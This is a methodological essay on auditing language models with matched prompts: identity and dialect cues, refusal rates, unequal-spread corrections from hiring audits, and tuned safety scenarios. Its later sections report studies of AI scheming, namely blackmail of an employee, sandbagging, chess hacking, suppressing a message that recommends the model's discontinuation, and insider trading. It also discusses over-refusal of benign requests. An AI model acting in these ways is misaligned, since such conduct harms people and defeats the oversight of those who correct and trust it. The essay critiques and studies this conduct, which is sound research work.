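Haq and Saldías's comparison of stated identity with dialect includes the control arm that such an audit lacks. They gave two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asked for a one-sentence response. In three arms, they described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, they rewrote the instruction, but not the unfinished sentence, in African American English or Singapore English. In the control arm, they gave the plain instruction in standard English and said nothing about the user.

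Qwen never refused, so the results all come from Gemma, with 2,201 answers in each arm:

| Arm | Refusal rate | Requests for clarification | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black | 28.9% | 630 | 7 |
| Stated White | 20.7% | 440 | 15 |
| Stated Singaporean | 18.8% | 408 | 6 |
| African American English | 5.4% | 116 | 3 |
| Standard English, nothing stated | 4.5% | 95 | 5 |
| Singapore English | 0.8% | 16 | 2 |

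Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets a request past the model's safety rules. African American English doesn't fit that description, because its refusal rate was about one point higher than that of the plain arm, which used standard English. Stating that the user is Black raised the rate by about 24 points over the plain arm. The effects of stated race and dialect have opposite signs only if the stated-White arm is the baseline. Singapore English is the only cue that brought refusals below the plain rate.

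Stating that the user is White raises the refusal rate by 16 points over the plain arm. This fits the warning about unmarked traits but doesn't prove it, because the stated arms also give the user's gender and job and include "I need help with this." Both dialect arms contain a version of that sentence and have low refusal rates, so it is probably not the main cause. The job could be. One answer to a stated-Black prompt about anarchism in Algeria ended by wishing the user luck with his sales work. Comparisons among the three stated arms are much cleaner because only one word changes. In those arms, the refusal rate was 8.3 points higher for the Black user than for the White user.

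Most of these answers are probably not refusals in the usual sense. Haq and Saldías searched for phrases such as "I cannot", but also for "please provide" and "I don't understand". Of the 1,743 answers they counted as refusals, 1,705 were requests for clarification and only 38 declined outright. The White user received the most outright refusals, but the difference (15 against 7) may be due to chance.

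Haq and Saldías defend the broad definition by arguing that the user doesn't get the requested sentence either way. They add that the unfinished sentences were identical in every arm, so a real need for clarification could not have been greater in one arm than in another. The first point is fair if the audit measures quality of service. The second leaves out the effect of the added words on the request. After "I need help with this", a sales executive's half-finished sentence can look like a pasting error, and asking for the rest is sensible. That would not explain why the Black user got more such requests than the White one, but it could explain much of the gap between prompts that state an identity and the plain instruction. Two reviewers read 504 answers and agreed with the keyword search almost every time, but they applied the same broad definition, so their agreement does not show that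 the model's safety training caused the requests for clarification.

### Choosing prompts by their outcomes

To show that identity rather than topic triggered the refusals, Haq and Saldías selected 706 prompts where Gemma completed the sentence in at least one arm and refused in at least one other. They argue that the stated identity is the most likely trigger because the sentence stayed the same. Within this set, they compared the stated-Black and stated-White arms using a two-proportion test and got a Z score of 11.32, where anything beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

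Mixed outcomes are weak evidence of a trigger, because chance produces them too. Suppose that identity had no effect and that Gemma refused every prompt at random with the overall probability of 13.2%. The chance of a mixed outcome over six arms would be

1 − 0.868⁶ − 0.132⁶ ≈ 0.57

or about 1,260 of the 2,201 prompts. Real prompts differ in how readily a model refuses them, which lowers the expected number, but there is no reason to expect it to be near zero.

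The selection also inflates the gap between arms. It leaves out prompts that Gemma completed in all six arms or refused in all six, which add equally to both sides of any comparison. Leaving them out keeps the difference of 182 refusals between the Black and White users but divides it by 706 instead of 2,201, so the gap grows from 8.3 percentage points to about 26. The same Z test on all 2,201 prompts gives a Z statistic of about 6.4, which is still strong evidence that the one-word change mattered and is the figure to report. An auditor who wants to study sensitive prompts in particular can choose them from one set of runs and measure the gap in a fresh set.

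### Cues that change the task or the tone

Sometimes the cue changes what the user is asking for. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen open models questions such as whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive. They used fifteen personas, covering gender, race, religion and disability, and three tasks: judging offensiveness, judging politeness, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also asked for the same classifications without a persona.

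Adding a persona greatly increased refusals in some models. When asked to judge offensiveness, Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of requests with a persona and almost none without one. Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates were highest for "a Black person" (14.67%) and "a White person" (12.34%), and were a little above 4% for both "a man" and "an able-bodied person". Comparing only the Black and White personas would have shown a difference of 2.33 percentage points and missed most of the variation.

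These personas ask the model to speak for a group rather than describe the user, though, so a model may decline because the prompt requires guessing what Black or White people find offensive. Adding a condition that asks how "a person" would classify the text would help separate that cause from a reaction to race.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing of the question. When asked to judge offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of persona prompts and the later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. In the Gemma family, however, Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. All sixteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of causes is more likely to hold today than the refusal rates.

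A cue can also change how a model answers without changing whether it answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 requests for career advice to a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 and to Llama-3.1-70B. They repeated each request with eight different descriptions of the user, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words like "might" and "perhaps" with younger men born in the United States (0.73 per 100 words) than with older women born there (0.40).

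In answers of about 150 words, that difference comes to one extra hedging word in every two answers. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, a total of 224 comparisons, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would make about eleven of them significant at the 5% level. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test, which seems right. Their audit also included no prompts without an identity, so it can't show whether GPT-4 hedged more than usual with the young men or less than usual with the older women.

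### How far cues for the same group disagree

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of cues against one another. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether someone's treatment of the user was illegal, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers conveyed a user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations with a real user of that race, or an explicit statement.

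Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the answer to every prompt from its value with no cue, then correlated these shifts. The shifts from two different kinds of cue for the same race had an average correlation of about 0.66. The shifts from the same kind of cue for Black and for White users had a correlation of about 0.98. The kind of cue therefore affected the answer more than the race it signaled did.

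The estimated racial gap also often changed direction between cues. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave statistically significant gaps of opposite sign. That count somewhat overstates the disagreement, because even a tiny gap is significant with up to a million prompts per cue, and names and earlier conversations mostly produced gaps close to zero. Still, a study using a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time.

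Tonneau and colleagues also ran a manipulation check, a test of whether a cue conveyed what the researcher intended. They showed the models the same prompts and asked them to label the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model labeled the user Black.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 99.3 |
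| African American English | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Earlier conversations | below 2 | below 2 |

A name audit that finds no racial gap in Llama-3.1 may therefore show only that the model did not infer race from most of the names. Dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo2's answers than in the other two models' answers, even though OLMo2 never labeled a user Black because of dialect. Something about the language itself, such as simpler sentences, may have changed the answers without any guess about race. Reading level did predict the answers in all nine combinations of task and model.

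### Remedies and what they cost

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues for each property and reporting the result for every cue along with the range. This multiplies the number of runs and often leaves the auditor without a single summary figure. Realistic cues also change more of the prompt. A plain statement of race adds little else, whereas writing in a dialect changes the wording of the request and including an earlier conversation introduces other topics.

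A no-cue arm is easy to add, and without one, Haq and Saldías's readers would not know that African American English left refusals almost unchanged. But it differs from the other arms in length and gives no information about the user, so the model may make its own assumptions. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 labeled nearly every user White, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "unknown". An arm with an uninformative statement of about the same length as the cues, such as "I'm an adult and I have a question," is also worth adding.

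The auditor can also test a suspected confounder by itself. If "Latoya" may suggest poverty, some prompts can say that the user grew up poor and give no name. If those words have no effect, poverty is a less likely explanation for the effect of the name. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a direct statement of poverty is much stronger than the hint in a name, and the two may not work in the same way. The test also does not address confounders the auditor has not thought of.

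Stating the confounder in both arms is usually better. Both users can say they grew up in a middle-class family, so that their names add less information about class. In experiments by Dafoe and colleagues, however, added details evened out beliefs about the subjects they covered and little else. Each detail also makes the prompt longer and less natural, and may reintroduce the problem of markedness. An auditor who worries that "nurse" suggests a woman could write "male nurse" in one arm, but people seldom write "female nurse", so the matching arm would read oddly. Having both users mention their gender in a separate sentence is less awkward.

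A story in which chance assigns the property would address many confounders at once, but such stories are rarely believable. A user might have won a premium account in a prize draw, but people don't become nurses by chance, and Dafoe and colleagues could not imagine such a story for race.

Manipulation checks are easy to run and can cover confounders as well as the intended property. After a prompt with a "lawyer" cue, the auditor can ask what the user does for a living and what the user probably wants the information for. Asking in a separate conversation keeps these questions from affecting the answer under study. The model's reply is only a clue to what influences its behavior, as OLMo2 illustrates, and a model that replies "unknown" may still respond to the cue.

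### A worked example with a nurse

Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 questions like "How much acetaminophen is dangerous for an adult?" and the model refuses 40% of the time. The auditor then adds "I'm a nurse and I'm preparing a leaflet on preventing poisoning. Thank you for your help." Refusals drop to 13%. The added words state a profession, give a purpose and express thanks, and any of these could have caused the drop.

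Testing every combination of the three parts takes eight arms. With invented refusal rates, the results might be:

| | Neither profession nor purpose | Profession only | Purpose only | Profession and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thanks | 40% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| With thanks | 39% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

Thanking the model lowers refusals by one point in every column, so politeness hardly matters. Stating the purpose alone lowers them by 18 points. Stating the profession alone lowers them by 4, but it lowers them by 8 when the user has already given the purpose, so the profession has no fixed share of the 27-point drop that all three changes produce together. An auditor who reported that the model refuses nurses 27 points less often would credit the profession with an effect that comes mostly from the purpose.

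The "profession only" column does not isolate the effect of the profession, because a model that reads "I'm a nurse" may infer that the question concerns a patient. The comparison between 22% and 14% isolates it better, since both versions state the same purpose, but it doesn't show whether any respectable occupation would have lowered refusals as much. An auditor can test this by adding an arm in which a teacher is preparing the leaflet. If the model refuses the teacher 21% of the time, mentioning a job accounts for 1 of the 8 points, and being a nurse instead of a teacher accounts for the other 7. If it refuses the teacher 14% of the time, there is no sign that nursing matters. A teacher is a better choice than a cashier, because it would be odd for a cashier to write leaflets about poisoning, and that oddity might itself affect the refusal rate.

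The auditor can add two more arms that replace the leaflet with a purpose unrelated to either job, such as writing a detective story. If the model still refuses the nurse less often than the teacher, the profession itself is probably the reason. The auditor can check this by asking the model, in new conversations, why each user wants the information. If the model answers that the nurse is probably asking about a patient and mentions the story only in passing, the two prompts did not convey the same purpose.

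With ten runs per question, the eight arms in the table need 16,000 answers, and every further arm needs another 2,000.

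## Choosing the prompts that stay the same

The choice of base prompt may bias a matched-pair comparison even though both members of the pair contain the same base prompt. The corresponding choice in a hiring audit is how strong a résumé to give both applicants. That choice can change the size of the measured gap and even its direction, an objection Heckman and Siegelman raised in 1993.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

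Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, gives a short version of the argument. An employer hires anyone whose productivity reaches a cutoff, c. Part of an applicant's productivity appears on the résumé, and the researcher fixes that part at the same level, x, for both groups. The rest, such as reliability or tact, is outside the researcher's control. Suppose that this uncontrolled part follows a normal distribution with an average of zero in both groups, and that the employer uses the same cutoff for everyone. Then

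Pr(hired) = Φ((x − c) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the uncontrolled part within the applicant's group, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

This employer does not discriminate, but its hiring rates for the two groups still differ if the uncontrolled part varies more in one group than in the other. An applicant with a weak résumé reaches the cutoff only if the uncontrolled part is unusually good, which is more common in the more varied group, so weak résumés favor that group. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the uncontrolled part is unusually bad, which is also more common in the more varied group, so strong résumés favor the less varied group.

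An audit can also miss real discrimination in the same way. In one of Heckman's examples, the variance is 2.25 for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants, and employers hold Black applicants to a cutoff that is 0.25 higher. If the researcher sets the résumés one unit below the white cutoff, the formula gives hiring rates of 20.2% for Black applicants and 15.9% for white applicants, so the audit would suggest discrimination against white applicants. Heckman concludes that audits can both hide real discrimination and show discrimination that doesn't exist.

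Heckman adds that researchers rarely report the level at which they fixed the applicants' qualifications, and suggests that this choice might explain the gaps in the Urban Institute's live audits. In Chicago, employers treated both testers alike in about 86% of 197 audits, chose only the white tester in 9.6% and chose only the Black tester in 4.5%. Heckman had not measured the spreads, so this was only a possibility. But a small difference in spread would be enough to produce some well-known gaps. For example, the formula gives Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates if employers apply one cutoff to everyone and the spread is 17% larger for applicants with white-sounding names.

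### From callbacks to refusals

Heckman and Neumark did not write about language models, so applying the argument to refusals is an inference. Suppose a model refuses when the risk it assigns to a request passes a threshold. Part of that risk comes from the severity of the base prompt, which is the same in both arms. The rest varies between base prompts of similar severity and between runs of the same prompt. If a cue changes how widely the rest varies, it changes the refusal rate even if the average assigned risk stays the same.

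The table shows refusal rates, in percent, for requests at five levels of severity. Plain prompts have a spread of 1. One cue widens the spread to 1.5, another adds half a unit to the perceived risk, and a third does both.

| Severity relative to the threshold | Plain | Wider spread | Added risk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 15.9 |
| −1 | 15.9 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 63.1 |
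| +1 | 84.1 | 74.8 | 93.3 | 84.1 |
| +2 | 97.7 | 90.9 | 99.4 | 95.2 |

The spread-widening cue raises refusals from 15.9% to 25.2% for requests one unit below the threshold, so an auditor who tests only those requests may conclude that the model treats the users the cue describes as less trustworthy. One unit above the threshold, the same cue lowers refusals from 84.1% to 74.8% and looks like a jailbreak. The cue that both shifts the threshold and widens the spread has no effect on requests one unit above the threshold, but it raises refusals by 21 percentage points for requests one unit below.

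If the distribution is symmetric, a change in spread can move a refusal rate toward or away from 50%, but not across it. The supreme-court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate for Swiss court paragraphs from well below 50% to well above it. A wider spread can't explain that, so on this account the claim must have raised the perceived risk. But spread alone could explain the gap in refusal rates that Haq and Saldías found between Black and White users, since both rates were below 30%.

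The source of the spread is less obvious. An employer who reads two identical résumés should reach the same decision about both, so Neumark has to assume that firms differ in how much the unseen qualities matter to them, or that employers guess at those qualities with random error. In a model, one source is temperature. If the response depends on a single choice between a token that opens a refusal and a token that opens an answer, a higher temperature pulls the refusal rate toward 50%, just as a wider spread does. Since both arms run at the same temperature, a difference in spread has to come from the cue. For example, a long preamble might make the model's scores depend less on the question after it.

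Neumark thinks the part of a hiring gap that comes from unequal spread is an artifact of the study. Real applicants have different levels of qualification. A group that gains from its wider spread at one level loses at another, so a gap measured at a single level is a poor guide to how firms treat real applicants. He also knows of no legal writing that treats such differences as discrimination.

For a model, a change in spread is better treated as a real effect. The spread-widening cue in the table makes the model refuse more of the mild requests and comply with more of the serious ones, so it distinguishes the two less well. Both changes matter for safety. The general conclusion that the model "refuses these users more" is an artifact when it is drawn from requests at one level of severity.

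### Recovering the effect from the slopes

When every résumé in a study is equally strong, each group has only one hiring rate, and a single pair of rates can't separate discrimination from a difference in spread. Neumark's solution is to vary the strength of the résumés. In a group with a wide spread, the uncontrolled part decides more cases, so a better résumé raises the hiring rate less. If the spread for white applicants is set at 1, the hiring rates are

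White applicants: Φ(βx − c)

Black applicants: Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ)

where β is the effect of résumé quality on perceived productivity, σ is the spread for Black applicants relative to white ones, and γ is the discount employers apply to Black applicants (negative if they discriminate against them). The white applicants' results give β and c. The Black applicants' slope is β/σ, so comparing the two slopes gives σ, and the level of the Black applicants' hiring rate then gives γ. Researchers estimate all of this at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to differ between groups.

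The same steps work on the last column of the refusal table. At severities of −1 and +1, the model refuses 15.9% and 84.1% of the plain prompts, or z values of −1 and 1. It refuses 36.9% and 84.1% of the prompts with the cue, or z values of about −0.33 and 1. Between the two severities, z rises by 2 in the plain arm and 1.33 in the cue arm, so the cue arm's spread is 2 / 1.33, or 1.5. Multiplying −0.33 by 1.5 gives −0.5, half a unit above the plain arm's −1. The cue therefore adds half a unit of perceived risk, as the table assumed.

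The method assumes a normal distribution and a threshold rule, and an employer who avoids overqualified applicants would violate the threshold rule. Its most important assumption is that β is the same for both groups. If employers give a Black applicant less credit for the same degree, discrimination flattens the slope, and the method wrongly treats this as a wider spread. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés did little for applicants with African-American-sounding names, and they interpreted this roughly as employers giving those applicants less credit.

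Neumark offers a partial test of the assumption that only the spread differs. If the assumption holds, the effects of experience, honors and every other credential should all shrink in the same proportion. A failed test is evidence against the assumption, but the test can't detect employers who discount every credential equally. In simulations with 2,000 applicants per group, the correction removed the bias. Neumark also tried one case in which the groups had different values of β. The method still found no discrimination where there was none and got its direction right where there was some.

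The correction suggests that the original gap of about 3 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data understated discrimination. Using all the résumé and neighborhood details, Neumark estimated that the spread was 26% larger for applicants with Black-sounding names. He attributed −7.0 points to discrimination and +4.5 to the wider spread, which would have helped these applicants if the résumés were weak for the jobs. However, the difference in spread could be due to chance, and the −7.0 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.0 points.

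### Ten studies after the correction

More than 80 field experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing appeared between 2000 and the late 2010s. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, found only ten that had varied the applicants' qualifications enough for the correction. After the correction, all four housing studies still showed discrimination. All 13 estimates from the six labor-market studies showed discrimination before the correction, but only six of those estimates did afterward.

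The table gives seven of the 13. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means fewer callbacks for the group listed.

| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Standard error of corrected gap | Spread relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 | 2.9 | 1.59 |
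| Malay (compared with Chinese), Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 7.8 | 0.97 |
| Black-sounding names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 | 4.0 | 1.26 |

The drop from 13 to six estimates showing discrimination makes the original studies look weaker than they are. The estimate for Pakistani applicants hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points because the corrected model estimates more quantities from the same data. Three of the seven estimates that no longer showed discrimination stayed negative but became too imprecise to rule out chance.

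The Malaysian result is also suspicious because a ratio of 0.11 would mean that the unseen qualities of Malay applicants vary only a ninth as much as those of Chinese applicants. It seems more likely that employers valued the two groups' credentials differently, which the method can't distinguish from a narrow spread. The data still easily passed the test of equal proportions, so passing that test provides little reassurance.

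Neumark and Rich suggest that housing results held up better because landlords care mainly about whether a tenant can pay, and an application can show that. Employers care about many things that a résumé leaves out. By analogy, a cue should change responses less when the base prompt states the purpose and context of a request than when it is a bare one-line question.

### Varying the severity of the request

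In a prompt audit, the severity of the request corresponds to résumé quality in a hiring audit. An auditor might ask about the daily limit for acetaminophen, then the dose at which it becomes dangerous, then the fatal dose, and finally how to hide a fatal dose in food. By sending each request with and without "I'm a nurse" in front of it, the auditor can compare how the refusal rate changes with severity in the two versions.

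The auditor needs to rank the requests by severity without using the results being compared. People can rate the requests, or the auditor can use the plain prompts' refusal rates from a separate set of runs.

The assumption of equal β is doubtful here because a cue can change how much severity matters. For a nurse, asking about a fatal dose may be hardly more suspicious than asking about the daily limit, since both could be part of the job. The nurse's curve would then be flatter, and an auditor using the correction would wrongly infer a wider spread. The auditor can run Neumark's test by varying a second feature, such as how much practical detail the user requests.

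Auditors often don't need to separate the two effects. Hiring researchers need the correction because they can test only a few levels of résumé and don't know how those levels compare with real applicants'. An auditor can run hundreds of requests at every level of severity and publish both curves. Neumark and Rich note that the bias disappears when a study's applicants match the real ones, so an auditor who knows how often users send requests at each level can weight the levels accordingly. Even an audit with one level of severity should report the refusal rate in the plain arm, so readers can judge how close the requests were to the threshold.

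### Scenarios tuned until something happens

Refusals are common enough to study at several levels. Deception and sabotage are rarer. A first scenario may produce neither, so researchers usually rewrite it until the behavior appears.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize this habit in research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had unintentionally prompted the signs they wanted to see.

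Summerfield and colleagues argue that the elaborate stories used in scheming research may themselves prompt the scheming. In one well-known study, a model working as a company's e-mail assistant blackmailed an employee after reading that he was having an affair. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The result shows that a model can blackmail someone, but it's a poor guide to how often one would do so in a less contrived setting.

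Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack adequate controls. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told some models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly and compared them with models told to answer correctly. The difference may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. They add that researchers shouldn't treat perfect behavior as the baseline, because random errors alone make a model imperfect.

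One of their suggestions is to keep the structure of a scenario and replace its story. Some shutdown experiments tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. A harmless equivalent would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, the shutdown result reflects conflicting instructions and isn't evidence of self-preservation.

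This criticism is strongest against claims about how often models scheme. A company looking for flaws in its safeguards has good reason to search for the worst scenario, and finding even one is informative. But using that scenario to explain the behavior is a problem.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* that adding a control arm afterward does not solve the problem. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to replace the model, and the model behaves well. They revise the scenario until the model misbehaves, then delete the threat of replacement and find less misbehavior. This drop does not show that the threat was the cause. The researchers chose this version because it produced an unusually high rate of misbehavior with the threat in place, so they should expect a lower rate after a change. That expected drop is called regression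 to the mean. The general mistake of using the same results to choose a test and to draw conclusions from it is called circular analysis.

Chance alone can create a large gap in this way. Suppose an auditor writes 50 drafts of a scenario that includes a threat and runs each one 20 times, on a model that misbehaves 10% of the time with or without the threat. There is about a 90% chance that the model will misbehave in at least five of the 20 runs of the worst draft. In 20 runs of that draft without the threat, it would misbehave twice on average. An auditor who compared those figures would think the threat had more than doubled the rate.

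Running both versions again would expose that error, but not a subtler one. The revisions also favor wording that happens to work in combination with the threat. Deleting the threat breaks that combination, but deleting an irrelevant paragraph might break it too. The gap between the two versions would reappear every time they were rerun, even though it might have little to do with self-preservation.

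### The Propensity Inference study

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly in response to Summerfield and colleagues' criticism. They studied unsanctioned behavior, their term for actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. They built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios. In one, a model drafting e-mails can fail to send a message that its user wants sent. In another, a model that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model.

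They varied 12 factors independently of one another:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
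| Whether the action would achieve its aim | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Label for the reasoning section |

The strategic factors are those that should matter to an agent calculating how to reach its goals. The study collected 628,653 runs using 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each run contained the action that the researchers had defined for that environment.

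Randomizing all the factors at once is more efficient than running separate matched pairs, because every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. Each estimate also averages over many settings of the other eleven factors, so a result is less likely to depend on one base prompt.

#### Safeguards against circular analysis

Models typically showed no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of the environments, so Järviniemi and colleagues also had to revise them, some of them about a dozen times. But they tested each revision on random combinations of factors, not just the combination they expected to be worst, and kept changes that raised the average rate of unsanctioned behavior. They also picked the models for these tests at random to avoid tuning the environments to one model's weaknesses. They registered their research questions and analysis in advance and listed their few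 departures from the plan.

The random combinations were uneven. Of all runs, 75% had a goal conflict and 89% had a stated goal, because the researchers expected these conditions to produce more cases. They acknowledge that revisions would then tend to suit the common conditions and make the rare ones look too safe. This could have inflated the effects of goals and goal conflicts. It is unlikely to be the main explanation for those effects, though, because 85% of runs also had an action that would achieve its aim, and that factor had only a small effect.

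#### Odds ratios and percentage points

The study reports effects as odds ratios. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. When an analysis covers several combinations of model and environment, each combination has its own b.

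They prefer odds ratios because the same difference in percentage points can represent very different changes:

| Change in rate | Percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 2.0 |

Odds ratios are better for comparing a factor's influence across models that misbehave at very different rates, while percentage points are better for calculating how many more bad responses a factor causes. If a service handles a million similar requests, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both mean 40,000 more bad responses. An auditor should report the two underlying rates so readers can calculate either measure.

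Unequal spread is still a problem when effects are measured as odds ratios. In the refusal table, the spread-widening cue has an odds ratio of 1.8 one unit below the threshold and 0.56 one unit above it. An ordinary logistic regression gives each factor a constant odds ratio, so it would average these opposite effects and might show no effect.

#### What the study found

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned actions, and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time, across models and environments. An effect this consistent is unlikely to come from the wording of one scenario.

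Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted behavior about equally well. For most of the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of what all 12 factors could explain. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable. They are unsure how to interpret the share, which partly reflects which factors they included.

Whether an action would achieve its aim had little influence on the models' behavior, which is some evidence that they were responding more to prominent features of the story than to likely consequences. But the conflicts and threats often filled several paragraphs, while the information about consequences was more subtle, so the models may have overlooked it.

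More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, with particularly large effects in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. When the researchers read the transcripts from the e-mail environment, they found that these models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent message. This counted as unsanctioned behavior because the user had asked for the message to be sent, but it may have been simple caution, so "misalignment" is probably the wrong name for the effect, even though it is statistically real.

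The effect of irrelevant material depended on the developer. With more of it, Anthropic's models showed more unsanctioned behavior, Meta's showed less, and Google's showed almost no change. An auditor who tested only one company's models could easily have mistaken that company's pattern for a general rule.

#### Limits of the design

GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behavior in ten of the 11 environments. When a rate is that close to zero, an experiment can't show which factors would lower it, and only a very strong factor would raise it noticeably. The estimates therefore depend most on the environments where a model misbehaves fairly often.

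Varying every factor independently also limited which scenarios the study could use. Järviniemi and colleagues struggled to write environments in which all 12 factors made sense, and several factors are missing from some of them. The spam-filter environment, for instance, has neither a goal conflict nor a threat. The study's 628,653 runs use only six basic scenarios, so they are much less varied than readers might expect from their number.

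The safeguards make comparisons between factors fairer, but the researchers still revised the environments to produce bad behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results may not carry over to more natural settings, especially since some models' outputs included suspicions of being tested. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also now about a year old.

### Prompts that models may have seen before

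Using a published scenario saves writing and tuning a new one, but a model may have encountered it in training. The Aithos Foundation, in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, tested this with an insider-trading scenario other researchers had published in November 2023. In the scenario, a model manages investments under pressure to improve results and receives a tip that would be illegal to use. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It ran the original and every variant 100 times on each of eight models.

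Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and at similar rates with variants of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer variants. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter variants. With the other variants, its rate was lower on average than with the published prompt, but it was still high and varied widely.

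An auditor who used only the published prompt would call Llama 3.3 highly prone to insider trading, while one who used a much shorter version would call it safe. Either prompt would also limit the effect a matched pair could show in one direction. A cue that encouraged the trade could raise the published prompt's 85% rate by at most 15 percentage points, and a cue that discouraged it could not lower the shorter prompt's rate of zero.

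Aithos suspects that training on the published prompt created a blind spot in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, but the evidence is weak. Some older models whose training data ended before the prompt appeared also did worst on it and on variants of similar length. Aithos suggests that the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to be especially effective at producing the behavior. This would be unsurprising if the prompt's creators chose the wording because it worked, and it could also explain the newer models' results. Qwen 3 also had similar results on unpublished variants, which is evidence against memorization of the exact text.

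Length may matter in its own right. It is hard to make a scenario much shorter without cutting some of the detail that puts pressure on the model, even if the request stays the same. A better test of exposure would compare the published prompt with an unpublished one that researchers had tuned just as heavily, in models trained before and after publication.

Exposure would be a particular problem for matched pairs because the plain arm often consists of the published text, while the other arm adds a cue. OR-Bench, the source of the defense-lawyer questions, is public. If a model had learned to answer those exact questions, adding any words might bring back refusals, and the auditor would wrongly attribute them to the words "defense lawyer". There is no direct evidence that this happened. An auditor can guard against it by rewording every base prompt before adding the cue, so that neither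 arm contains the published text.

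## Comparing the effect with that of harmless rewording

Switching the name on a profile changed GPT-oss-120b's answer in about 12% of the pairs in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. This flip rate alone is weak evidence about race, because some answers change when an auditor sends the same prompt twice, and more change after any edit, even one that keeps the meaning. The auditor has to measure both kinds of change before attributing flips to the racial cue.

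### Flips between identical runs

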